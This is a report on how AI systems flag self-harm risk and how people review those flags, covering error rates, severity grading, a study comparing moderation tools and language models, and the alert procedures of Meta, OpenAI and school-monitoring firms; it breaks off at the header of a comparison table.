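# Human review of AI-flagged self-harm risk: what reviewers are told, how often the system errs, and what safeguards it needs

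## What self-harm moderation tries to do, and why people review the flags

Self-harm moderation means finding posts, messages and conversations that concern suicide or self-harm, and deciding what to do about them. On large services, software does most of the finding. It scans more text than any staff could read and flags whatever may show risk. Often a reviewer, employed or contracted by the company, then examines the flagged item and chooses a response. The response can be no action, a message with a helpline number, an alert to a parent, or a call to the emergency services.

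### Two questions about one post

Content harm is the danger that a post could hurt the people who see it, and author risk is the danger that its author will come to harm. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond the Flag* that both are called "suicide content detection". However, a measure of one cannot be used as a measure of the other.

An invented post might read, "I've said my goodbyes. You were all good to me." A reviewer checking only for content harm could reasonably leave it up, because it describes no method and urges nobody to do anything. If the reviewer were assessing author risk, they would treat the post as urgent, but might also want it to stay visible for a while so that friends can answer it.

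By contrast, material that encourages other people to take their own lives should come down, even though its author may be in no danger. Earlier research mostly tried to predict the author's risk, so it gave such material little attention. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) therefore sorts content into five classes by its legality, harmfulness and relation to suicide, without grading the author. Some posts raise both problems. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour* (Shoib, Chandradasa and colleagues, 2022), a review of 28 articles, concluded that a public announcement of suicide may help others to foresee the act and may also harm those who read it.

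### Three settings

A social network post has both an author and an audience, so moderation there involves both author risk and content harm. According to PBS's *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search for terms* (2026), Instagram says it keeps suicide and self-harm content out of teenagers' search results, which limits content harm. It also says it will alert supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for such terms, which responds to author risk.

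A conversation with a chatbot has no audience beyond the user, whom the chatbot's replies could harm. Companies try to control those replies mainly by training the model, so flagging and review deal almost wholly with author risk, meaning risk to the person writing the messages. Evidence of that risk can also take longer to build up than in a single post. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes risk that becomes clear only over time.

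School-monitoring services sell schools software that scans what pupils write, search for and read online. The school gives the service access to pupils' accounts or devices, and school staff receive an alert with the pupil's name and the flagged material. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 such companies in the United States, 12 of which reported monitoring pupils around the clock, including outside school. One of them, Gaggle, serves more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 districts, according to *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026).

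Only six of the 14 companies reported having a human team that reviews the software's alerts. With the others, the first person to read an alert may be a school employee. But the count comes from company websites and may be too low. Education Week (2021) reported that Gaggle, which is not among the six, uses trained reviewers.

### How the practice arose

The British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans made an early public attempt to flag self-harm risk on Twitter with Samaritans Radar, launched on 29 October 2014. Subscribers chose which accounts to monitor, and the software emailed them when a tweet from one of those accounts matched a list of keywords and phrases. The email included guidance on how to offer support. Samaritans says it suspended the tool on 7 November after criticism that included serious concerns about privacy. It closed Radar permanently on 10 March 2015. The subscriber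 who received an alert, usually a friend with no particular training, was also the human check on it.

Facebook had for years relied on users to report worrying posts to its staff. In March 2017 it began a limited test in the United States of software that looked for such posts without waiting for a report (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017, *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools*). Staff reviewed the posts it flagged. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had written that year that some suicides, including some that people streamed live, might have been prevented if someone had noticed and reported them sooner. In November Facebook extended the software beyond the United States but left out the European Union, where privacy rules restrict the use of data, as *Facebook trains artificial intelligence to spot suicidal signs* (2017) notes.

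The company has published some figures since then. Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, counted over 100 wellness checks in a month, meaning visits by police or other emergency responders to see whether a person is safe. Card (2018), in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*, reported a total of more than 1,000 by September 2018. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported making over 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025. That last figure does not separate software flags from users' reports, so it can't be used to measure the growth of automated detection. None of these figures measures how many visits found someone in danger.

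Chatbot companies adopted the practice later. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described human review of conversations in which users planned to hurt others, and said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police. By mid-2026, both OpenAI and Meta had announced that people review self-harm flags before a safety notification is sent, a message telling a parent or chosen contact that a user may be at risk.

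### Counting the errors

Detection software typically gives each item a score and flags those that score above a threshold. Wherever the company sets the threshold, the software will flag some items where there is no real risk (false positives) and miss some where there is (false negatives). The table shows both kinds of error in 100 invented posts, ten of them by people in danger.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
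|---|---|---|---|
| Author at risk | 8 | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Author not at risk | 9 (false positives) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the software flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 81 of 90, or 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8 of 17, or 47%. So more than half of a system's flags can be wrong even when its recall and specificity are fairly high.

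A lower threshold might catch all ten people at risk but also flag 27 harmless posts. Recall would rise to 100%, but specificity would fall to 70% and precision to 27%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this trade-off when it says that useful recall means tolerating some false positives.

Real cases are also far rarer than one in ten. OpenAI estimates that five in 10,000 ChatGPT messages (0.05%) contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. If software with the table's recall and specificity scanned 10,000 ChatGPT messages, it would raise about four correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. This many false flags can overwhelm reviewers or lead companies to intervene with people who were never at risk.

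All three measures depend on knowing which posts come from people in danger. A clinician or reviewer usually judges this by reading the text, so the software's "errors" are disagreements with that person's judgement.

### A clinical scale for severity

A yes-or-no flag puts a passing mention of suicide in the same pile as an attempt under way. Clinicians grade severity instead, and many use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). It is a set of plain questions about whether and when a person has thought about suicide, prepared for it or attempted it, as Columbia Psychiatry's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)* explains. One part grades suicidal thoughts in five steps, which a study of people in the Nairobi area, *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder*, lists as follows:

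1. a wish to be dead
2. active but non-specific thoughts of suicide
3. thoughts that include a method
4. intent to act
5. intent with a plan

Other parts cover how intense the thoughts are, what the person has done, and how dangerous any attempt was.

The grades matter because they lead to different responses. High risk requires safety precautions and further assessment, whereas an outpatient referral can be enough for low or moderate risk. The Columbia Lighthouse Project, which runs the scale, asks users in its *FAQ* not to treat the lower grades like the highest.

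A clinician using this scale can ask the person follow-up questions, but moderation software and reviewers have only what the person wrote. Krishnan and colleagues adapted the scale to single posts with four levels: Indicator (a mention of suicide with no clear personal risk), Ideation (passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress), Behavior (active thoughts with signs such as a method in mind) and Attempt (a past or imminent attempt, or acute crisis). A farewell like the invented one above counts as Attempt.

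### Why a person should look

The most obvious reason people review the flags is that the same words can mean different things depending on who writes them. Card's *Under the hood* (2018) describes how Facebook's engineers began with keywords that experts associated with suicide, but found that simple rules could not distinguish a genuine cry for help from a student's exaggerated complaint about homework. They moved to machine learning, but Card writes that the early model caught too many harmless posts to be a useful filter for the review team. To fix this, engineers retrained it on posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged not to show a person at risk.

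Quoting or reusing material can cause a different kind of mistake. Bluesky, a social network that applies its self-harm label largely by automation, put the label on a cluster of posts that shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of the history of slavery. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) attributes the error to classifying the image by its appearance without regard to the intent behind it. A person who read the caption would probably have recognized the protest immediately.

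Schoolwork can also set off false alarms. Over ten months, Gaggle sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district of Lawrence, Kansas. Officials there judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis of public records published in Colorado Politics as *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). This is not an error rate for self-harm flags alone, because Gaggle also looks for violence and bullying.

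A false positive in self-harm moderation can do more harm than one in a spam filter, where someone loses an email. It can bring police to a person's door or tell a parent something a teenager had confided to nobody. A false negative can leave someone alone in an emergency. These risks are the strongest reason for the rule in Samaritans' *Implementing effective moderation for self-harm and suicide content* that companies should never rely solely on AI and should use it to prioritise content for human moderation. The rule does not require a person to see every item, and Samaritans lists removing content with particular words or themes, blocking images already known to be harmful and closing false reports among the jobs suitable for software. Those jobs mostly concern content harm, where a mistake is easier to undo than a wellness check.

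### What a human reviewer cannot fix

People review flags more slowly than software does, and minutes count in an emergency. OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that it tries to review safety notifications in under one hour. Employing reviewers is also expensive. Rosen described thousands of staff reviewing reports of all kinds at Facebook in 2017, with a dedicated group trained in suicide and self-harm. Every false positive takes up some of their time.

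Reviewers also disagree with one another. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)* (Posner, Brent and colleagues, 2010) leaves the finding to the judgement of whoever administers the form. Specialists with a written guide can largely agree. When three psychiatrists separately graded the same 20 posts for Krishnan and colleagues, any two of them differed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. But 20 posts is a very small sample, all three psychiatrists worked in the same hospital department, and company reviewers are not usually psychiatrists. On a different task, judging whether a chatbot had replied well to a person in distress, OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

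Human review does not guarantee a calm response either. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Orwell's Classroom* describes a 13-year-old who wrote in a school assignment about a past suicide attempt and the therapy that followed. Gaggle reported the essay, and school officials reacted as though the crisis were current. The project campaigns against such monitoring, and its account relies on the student's recollection. If the account is right, people could have recognised that the student was describing recovery but did not.

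Human review means that strangers read private material, which can then leak. When reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked Vancouver Public Schools in Washington State about the content that Gaggle flags, officials accidentally sent them links to screenshots of students' writing. The files had no password, and in some of them, Newsday reports, students described their own suicide attempts.

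## How software decides that a message shows self-harm risk

Companies choose what their software reads, how it scores the text, and what score is high enough to flag a message. These choices determine which cases reach a reviewer.

### What the software reads

Crisis Text Line, a text-message helpline, used a model to find high-risk texters so that counsellors could answer them sooner. According to the helpline's *Detecting Crisis*, the model analysed only a person's opening messages, though the helpline planned a version that would follow the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a small AI model that scans ongoing conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude.

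A search may be only a few words long, so it gives software even less evidence of risk. Google's early response was to show the Samaritans helpline to people who searched for ways to end their lives (World Economic Forum, *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide*, 2017). Everyone who typed the words saw the same helpline, so Google did not have to work out who was in danger. Instagram's alerts to parents, which have more serious consequences, depend on repeated searches.

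On a social network, software can also read what other people write in reply. Facebook made heavy use of this.

### Keyword lists and Facebook's early classifier

A keyword list like the one behind Samaritans Radar is the simplest kind of detector. Staff can easily see why it flagged a message and can add a phrase in minutes. But a list ignores the rest of the sentence, and a list of explicit terms misses people who express themselves indirectly. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese group chats, found that 37.6% of the high-risk excerpts contained only indirect expressions.

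Facebook replaced its keyword rules with trained classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) says the early version learned from posts that friends and family had reported, together with reviewers' decisions on them. The software split each post into short chunks of text and counted how often each chunk appeared in posts that expressed suicidal thoughts and in posts that did not. It gave a positive weight to chunks that were more common in the suicidal posts and a negative weight to those more common in the others.

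To score a new post, the software added up the weights of its chunks. Suppose that "goodbye" had a weight of +1.2, "everyone" +0.4 and "see you Monday" −2.0. A post containing only the first two would score +1.6, but adding the third would lower the score to −0.4. The main advantage over a keyword list is that the score depends on all the chunks in a post, not on a single phrase.

A second classifier scored the comments under the post. Friends often know whether the author is joking, so a comment such as "Are you OK?" suggested they had taken the post seriously. Comments also helped to show how urgent a post was. People tended to write things like "Tell me where you are" when someone was in imminent danger, and "I'm here for you" when the post was less urgent. Facebook later trained a separate classifier on comments from cases that reviewers had escalated for possible in-person intervention.

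The software then used a random forest to combine the scores for the post and its comments with other details, including the time of day and the day of the week. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests. In the most effective version, text accounted for 80% of the inputs' total importance, and circumstantial details, such as the number of reactions, accounted for the other 20%. A post with a high enough combined score went to a reviewer. Rosen wrote that Facebook also used the technology on live streams.

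Comments are a useful signal, but they take time to arrive, an isolated person may receive none, and a private conversation with a chatbot has none. Facebook's classifier was trained on examples from posts that somebody had reported, so it probably learned best to detect the kinds of distress that friends already notice. Facebook's description of the system doesn't give its precision or recall, and since 2021 has carried a notice that it may be out of date.

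### Moderation endpoints

Few companies have Facebook's supply of reported posts. Many instead send their text to a moderation endpoint, an online service that returns scores for different kinds of harmful content. OpenAI runs a widely used one and charges nothing for it. The company's guide, OpenAI's *Moderation*, lists three categories for self-harm:

- "self-harm" covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts it.
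- "self-harm/intent" covers statements by people who say they are harming themselves or intend to.
- "self-harm/instructions" covers content that encourages the act or explains how to do it.

Only the intent category deals directly with whether the writer is at risk. The other two mainly concern whether the content could cause harm, so a company that adds all three together mixes two different judgments.

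The model gives each category a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the content belongs there. This score is easily mistaken for a measure of severity. A plain description of self-harm that happened years ago could score higher than an ambiguous farewell from someone in immediate danger, because its subject is clearer.

The endpoint also returns a yes-or-no flag, based on a threshold that OpenAI sets and the guide does not state. The threshold can be below 0.5. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer describes an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. Developers can also apply their own thresholds to the scores. However, OpenAI warns that custom thresholds may need recalibration when it upgrades the model, so a company that keeps the same threshold could flag more or fewer people than before.

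How low the threshold for flagging a message can reasonably be depends on what happens after the flag. Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. A flag displays a banner pointing to helplines, which is a minor inconvenience for a novelist. A company that called the police in response to flags would need to be far more selective.

What a system flags depends as much on its categories of harm as on its threshold. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, ran 258 counselling transcripts through three moderation systems. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 2% of the material and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags were for specialised advice, which counsellors naturally give. Two services can therefore disagree about the same conversation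 because their makers defined harm differently. OpenAI's endpoint continued to use its own fixed categories even when the researchers supplied another system's definitions. The test covered every kind of harm, so it does not show which system is best at finding suicide risk.

### Language models given a written policy

A company can have a general-purpose language model classify messages by writing its own definitions in ordinary prose, sending them to the model with each message, and asking for a category. In their prompt, Krishnan and colleagues describe their four severity levels, explain a few distinctions (for example, that someone worried about a friend belongs in the lowest level), and ask for a single letter in reply.

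This approach need not produce a score. Without one, the threshold depends partly on how the instructions are worded, because telling the model to choose the higher level when in doubt has much the same effect as lowering a numerical threshold. Staff can change the policy by editing a paragraph, without collecting new training data. The drawbacks are cost and speed. Krishnan and colleagues measured about $1.05 per 1,000 posts and 0.56 seconds per post for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, while OpenAI's endpoint was free and took 0.22 seconds.

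### Measuring how well software grades severity

Software that also graded severity could put the most urgent cases at the top of a reviewer's queue, but only if its grades were reliable. Researchers often measure this with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the earlier example of 100 posts, precision was 47% and recall was 80%, which gives an F1 of 0.59. F1 is closer to the lower of the two figures, so high recall cannot fully make up for poor precision.

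When a system sorts posts into several severity levels, researchers can calculate F1 for each level and average the results. This average, called macro F1, gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. The table shows eight invented posts, two at each of Krishnan and colleagues' four levels.

| Correct level | Labels the software gave | F1 for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Indicator, Indicator | 0.67 |
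| Ideation | Indicator, Indicator | 0 |
| Behavior | Attempt, Attempt | 0 |
| Attempt | Attempt, Attempt | 0.67 |

The software found both Indicator posts, but only half of its Indicator labels were right, so its F1 for that level is 0.67. The same is true of Attempt. The other two levels score 0, so macro F1, the average across the four levels, is 0.33. The software never confused the two lower levels with the two higher ones, so its F1 for separating high from low severity is a perfect 1, and a vendor could truthfully report either that or the 0.33.

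### "Beyond the Flag"

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in real posts. They collected 516 from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, by browsing it over one week in May 2026. Jungjin Kim, a psychiatrist and co-author, graded every post from its text alone, putting 127 in Indicator, 54 in Ideation, 123 in Behavior and 212 in Attempt. Two other psychiatrists regraded 20 of the posts and mostly agreed with him, but he alone graded the other 496.

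OpenAI's endpoint does not grade severity, so the researchers converted its scores into four levels using hand-picked cut points. The language models received the clinical prompt but no example posts. For comparison, the researchers also trained simpler classifiers on the posts and tested them on posts held back from training.

| Method | F1, high against low severity | Macro F1, four levels | Exact level correct |
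|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI endpoint, weighted scores | 0.860 | 0.395 | 49% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.858 | 0.400 | 57% |
| Classifier using MentalBERT, a model trained on mental-health posts | 0.818 | 0.487 | 54% |
| GPT-4o, clinical prompt | 0.724 | 0.509 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5, clinical prompt | 0.773 | 0.520 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinical prompt | 0.836 | 0.562 | 59% |
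| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning before the answer | 0.710 | 0.435 | 45% |

The endpoint did best at separating high from low severity and worst at telling the four levels apart. It labelled too many posts as Attempt, including 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts. With so many posts labelled Attempt, a reviewer would have little basis for deciding which to read first.

Even the 0.860 is less impressive than it looks. Behavior and Attempt made up 335 of the 516 posts, so a program that called every post high-severity would have scored 0.787. GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 scored lower than that. They graded the four levels better than the endpoint did, but a company that only wanted to separate the more serious posts from the rest would have had no reason to choose them.

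Claude Haiku 4.5 graded severity best. It was within one level of the psychiatrist on 89% of posts, though it missed the exact level on about four in ten. Its F1 was 0.786 for Indicator, 0.676 for Attempt and 0.467 for Behavior. No method scored above 0.324 for Ideation. There were few Ideation posts to judge by, and passive suicidal thoughts are hard to distinguish from general distress in a single post. The word-frequency classifier never used the Ideation label, yet it got more posts exactly right than any method except Claude Haiku 4.5. This kind of failure is easier to see in macro F1 than in plain accuracy.

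More elaborate methods mostly did not help. Having three models vote produced a macro F1 of 0.542, lower than the best of the three alone. Adding graded examples to the prompt raised the share of exact matches from about 60% to 65% at best but barely changed macro F1. Claude Fable 5 did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 and cost nearly seven times as much.

Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason step by step before choosing a level did not reliably improve its grades, though the written reasons may still be useful to a reviewer. On the Reddit posts, reasoning lowered macro F1 from 0.562 to 0.435. On 405 single sentences that a clinician had written for testing, it raised exact matches from 72% to 77% but slightly lowered F1 for high against low severity, from 0.879 to 0.852. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps with short, clear statements but leads the model away from the definitions when posts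 are long and untidy. That is plausible, but two sets of text are too few to confirm it.

The sentences also included ordinary remarks about being happy, sad or angry, with no mention of suicide. On this set, the endpoint's F1 score for distinguishing high from low severity fell to 0.40–0.43 because it overestimated the severity of many milder statements.

#### How far the results reach

Every Reddit post in the study came from a crisis forum. The study therefore did not test how well software finds a worrying post among ordinary ones, where even a small false-positive rate produces many false flags. The researchers also favoured posts that seemed to belong to under-represented risk levels, so the share of posts at each level does not reflect the forum as a whole. All the posts were in English.

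A more serious problem is that Kim defined the levels, wrote the clinical prompt and assigned the grades. He finished the definitions and the prompt before he graded anything, so he could not adjust the prompt to fit his grades. But the language models received his definitions and the endpoint did not, so their higher scores partly measure agreement with one doctor's view of where each level begins and ends. Kim and another of the three authors also list an affiliation with Wondi AI, a company in this field.

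The paper's full title claims that "Clinical Framing Closes the Moderation Gap", which goes further than the experiment supports. The researchers did not test the same models with a prompt that named the levels without defining them, so they cannot separate the effect of the clinical wording from the effect of using a general-purpose language model. They acknowledge this, and also that better cut points might have improved the endpoint's grades. The experiment still supports the narrower but useful finding that a company should not read the endpoint's score as a measure of how much danger someone is in.

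### Risk that builds up over a conversation

The Reddit posts each stood alone, but the meaning of a chat message often depends on the messages around it. Wang and colleagues tested this with 13,312 excerpts from 20 public Telegram groups where people discussed suicide in Chinese. The excerpts averaged about 19 messages, and the researchers graded them on six levels adapted from the C-SSRS.

The researchers then showed the models only the message that had raised suspicion, without the surrounding chat. Most models did worse, though often only modestly. Macro F1 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.764 to 0.734. Models the researchers had trained specially for the task could lose more, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.842 to 0.749. Hiding the suicide-related keywords usually had less effect, and a few models improved.

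The models did worst at recognising suicide attempts when they saw only the first part of a chat, and they improved only once most of the conversation was visible. A company must therefore choose between acting on weaker evidence and waiting for more, which may mean flagging an emergency too late. A model's overall accuracy can hide how often it misses attempts. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, had nearly the same accuracy across all levels, about 75%, but V3 recognised 45% of attempts and R1 recognised 82%.

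These figures may make the software look better than it is. Language models helped label the excerpts, and the researchers dropped many that the models disagreed on, which were probably the hard ones.

In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). The company has since added what it calls safety summaries, short notes on earlier signs of risk that the system keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that recent updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. These figures come from the company's own tests on deliberately difficult cases, and it does not give the starting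 rates.

Anthropic's tests show a similar weakness. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. Both companies measured the chatbot's replies, which can be appropriate even when nobody flags the conversation for review, so these figures are only indirect evidence about detection.

Counting warning signs across a conversation may work better than judging each message separately. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 705 chatbot conversations and found that signs of psychologically risky replies tended to recur from one reply to the next and to appear together. The study looked at the chatbot's replies, so the idea still needs testing on users' messages. It is also hard for outsiders to tell which companies use this kind of method. Partnership on AI (2026), which develops guidance for the industry,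 describes chatbots as detecting and evaluating risk in different and often opaque ways.

### Other languages, speech and images

Software usually has far more English text to learn from than text in any other language. In 2018, Facebook addressed this by giving words with similar meanings in different languages similar sets of numbers, so that examples in one language could help with another. OpenAI rebuilt its moderation endpoint in 2024 and tested it in 40 languages. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports better results than the previous version in 98% of them, with especially large gains in Telugu, Bengali and Marathi. But the test covered all kinds of harmful content, not only self-harm, and the new version could still perform poorly in languages where the old one was weak.

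Developers claim that newer moderation models cover as many as 119 languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that much of the training material is machine-translated from English. A model trained on such material can learn the Thai words for suicide without learning how Thai speakers talk about wanting to die. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) compares original with translated data in six languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Thai, and says that earlier work had not done so systematically.

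OpenAI's endpoint does not accept audio, so a company would have to transcribe voice messages before using it. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested this kind of method on Chinese speech. The method matched or beat models built only for Chinese, but its results differed greatly between the development data and the final test data. A company would be unwise to trust such a system without first testing it on its own users' messages.

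The endpoint accepts images, alone or with text, for all three self-harm categories. Combinations of the two are difficult to classify. A photograph of a tidy, empty room is unremarkable, and so is the caption "Please look after the cat", but together they could be a farewell. *ShieldVLM* (2025) presents a model that analyzes image and text together to detect harmful content in general, and reports better results than existing services. Krishnan and colleagues excluded posts that consisted only of an image, so their study does not measure how well software grades the severity of what a picture shows.

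## How a flag reaches a person and what the reviewer can do

After the software flags a message, the case usually joins a queue. A reviewer reads what the company's system displays, then closes the case, passes it to a colleague or contacts someone outside the company. Companies have described the alerts they send in some detail but have said much less about the queue and the reviewer's work. Outsiders know some parts of the process only from journalists and lawsuits.

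### The queue

A queue grows quickly when flags arrive faster than reviewers can read them. Suppose one reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, and so reads 12 an hour, while 20 arrive. The queue grows by eight an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 64 flags are waiting, and if they are reviewed in order of arrival, the next flag to come in will wait more than five hours.

Ranking flags by urgency can help reviewers reach an emergency sooner. Facebook's software used friends' comments as clues to urgency, and Crisis Text Line used its model to move high-risk texters ahead of others. But the ranking depends on how accurately the software judges severity, and OpenAI's endpoint overrated the severity of many posts in Krishnan and colleagues' test.

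Ranking also doesn't reduce the total amount of work. In the example, the reviewer still falls eight flags further behind every hour, and nobody may ever read the cases at the bottom, which could include an indirect farewell that the software scored low. To catch up, the company would have to hire more reviewers or raise the threshold, and a higher threshold means more missed cases.

### What the reviewer opens

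OpenAI describes its reviewers' work in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mainly about threats of violence. Trained staff read the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and consider any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. OpenAI says it gives them the wider context because software may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing what the user meant.

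The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it a lower priority, find that the user broke the company's rules, or escalate it. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate for longer and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

Many of these steps would suit a self-harm case, but a ban, OpenAI's main penalty for a user who plans an attack, would do little to protect someone who is suicidal. A self-harm reviewer needs some way to bring in another person. OpenAI has a small team for that work, but the post does not make clear whether its members read as much of a user's history as threat reviewers do.

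Reviewers at Gaggle, a school-monitoring company, may start with less information. The software sends them a screenshot, according to The Seattle Times and AP's *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. That may be enough when a pupil has directly stated their intent, but a screenshot of an essay or a piece of fiction could easily leave out the assignment that explains it.

### Meta's two paths

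Meta handles posts on Facebook and Instagram differently from conversations with Meta AI, its chatbot. When the company learns of a post that suggests a credible risk of suicide, it alerts the emergency services, who can carry out a wellness check. Meta reports 19,000 such referrals worldwide for 2025, or about 52 a day. It does not say how many posts its staff examined, so readers cannot tell from this figure how selective the reviewers were.

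Meta announced in July 2026 that it would alert a supervising parent when a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggested that the teenager might be at risk. It built a separate AI system to find these conversations, including ones that refer to self-harm only subtly. Because an alert can be very distressing for a parent, someone at the company reviews every flagged chat before the alert goes out. Meta links this review to the period when it is still improving its detection, so it may not intend to review every chat permanently.

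Meta also tells its reviewers that if a teenager's intent is ambiguous, the parent should be alerted. The company accepts that some parents will be alerted without real cause for concern.

The 100 invented posts from earlier, treated here as chats, illustrate the rule's effect. The software flagged 17 of them, eight correctly and nine wrongly. Suppose the reviewer can tell that five of the nine false positives are harmless but is unsure about the other four. Under Meta's rule, parents would then receive 12 alerts, eight of them correct. Review would raise precision from 47% to 67% without dropping any of the eight correct flags.

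Now suppose that three of the eight real cases also look ambiguous, and that the company tells reviewers to drop anything doubtful. Parents would receive only five alerts, all correct, but three teenagers in danger would get no help from the system. Neither rule would catch the two real cases that the software never flagged.

The alerts reach only parents who use Instagram's parental supervision. In July they were available in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. Other teenagers still get helpline numbers and a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult.

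Meta was also still building the ability to contact emergency services about conversations with Meta AI, for both adults and teenagers. It could already do so when someone posted the same words on Facebook.

### OpenAI's notices to parents

OpenAI introduced notifications for parents in September 2025 and described the process in *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian edition of its parental controls announcement. A parent and a teenager first link their ChatGPT accounts. If the software then detects possible self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless they have opted out.

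Like Meta, OpenAI would rather send parents some false alarms than stay silent. It shares only the information parents need to keep their teenager safe, and parents cannot read the conversations.

OpenAI has used several phrases for what its reviewers look for. The announcement refers to "acute distress", while *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) refers to "possible signs of serious self harm". The help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes activity that may indicate "serious self-harm concerns". A teenager having a panic attack could be in acute distress without any thought of self-harm. Reviewers presumably work from more exact instructions, but a parent reading these documents could not tell whether a panic attack like this would lead to a notice.

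In July 2026 OpenAI extended the notices to cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It says it does not intend the notices to cover fiction, gaming, discussion of the news or general anger.

### Trusted Contact

Adults have had a similar option since May 2026. Trusted Contact lets a ChatGPT user name one adult, such as a friend or relative, whom OpenAI may notify in a crisis. The feature becomes active only if the contact accepts the invitation within a week. The contact does not need a ChatGPT account.

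When the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to start. The trained team then reviews the case. If the reviewers agree that the conversation may indicate a serious concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, by text message or in the app.

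Warning users first gives them a chance to ask for help in their own words, and means the notice should not come as a surprise. But the warning comes before a person has checked the flag, so users flagged by mistake will see it too, even if the reviewer later closes the case.

The notice contains no part of the conversation. OpenAI says this message gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and includes a request that the contact check in. This protects the user's privacy, but the contact cannot judge from the notice whether the reviewer was right. For example, a sister might recognize an alarming line from her brother's screenplay if the notice included it.

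The contact has to find out more by asking the person. OpenAI's help page *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to talk to the person calmly and in private, and to ask directly about suicide if they are worried. It says contacts who cannot reach the person should try another way or consider asking someone else to check on them, and should call emergency services if they believe the person is in immediate danger. OpenAI stresses that contacts are not solely responsible for anyone's safety. But the decision to call for emergency help can fall to a contact who has not read the conversation, even though the company's reviewers have.

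### Gaggle's staged review

In schools, people make at least two decisions about a serious flag. Gaggle's employees first look at the screenshot, and if they confirm that the problem might be serious, the company alerts the school. School staff then decide what to do about the pupil.

If Gaggle's reviewers think that a pupil is in imminent danger, they telephone school officials directly, which avoids the risk of an alert going unread. The Seattle Times and AP report that in the rare cases where nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police for a wellness check.

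Unlike Meta's reviewers or a ChatGPT user's trusted contact, school staff both know the pupil and can see the flagged material. They can compare the words with what they know of the pupil's health, friends and schoolwork. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told the reporters of receiving three or four alerts a month and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half of the cases. Families often had not known that anything was wrong. These are one counsellor's recollections, but they suggest that the school's decision is more than a formality.

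### The procedures side by side

The table compares the procedures as the companies and reporters describe them. "Not stated" means these accounts leave the point out, though the company may have an internal rule about it.

| Service | What triggers review | Who reviews | Time target | Possible actions | What the user is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
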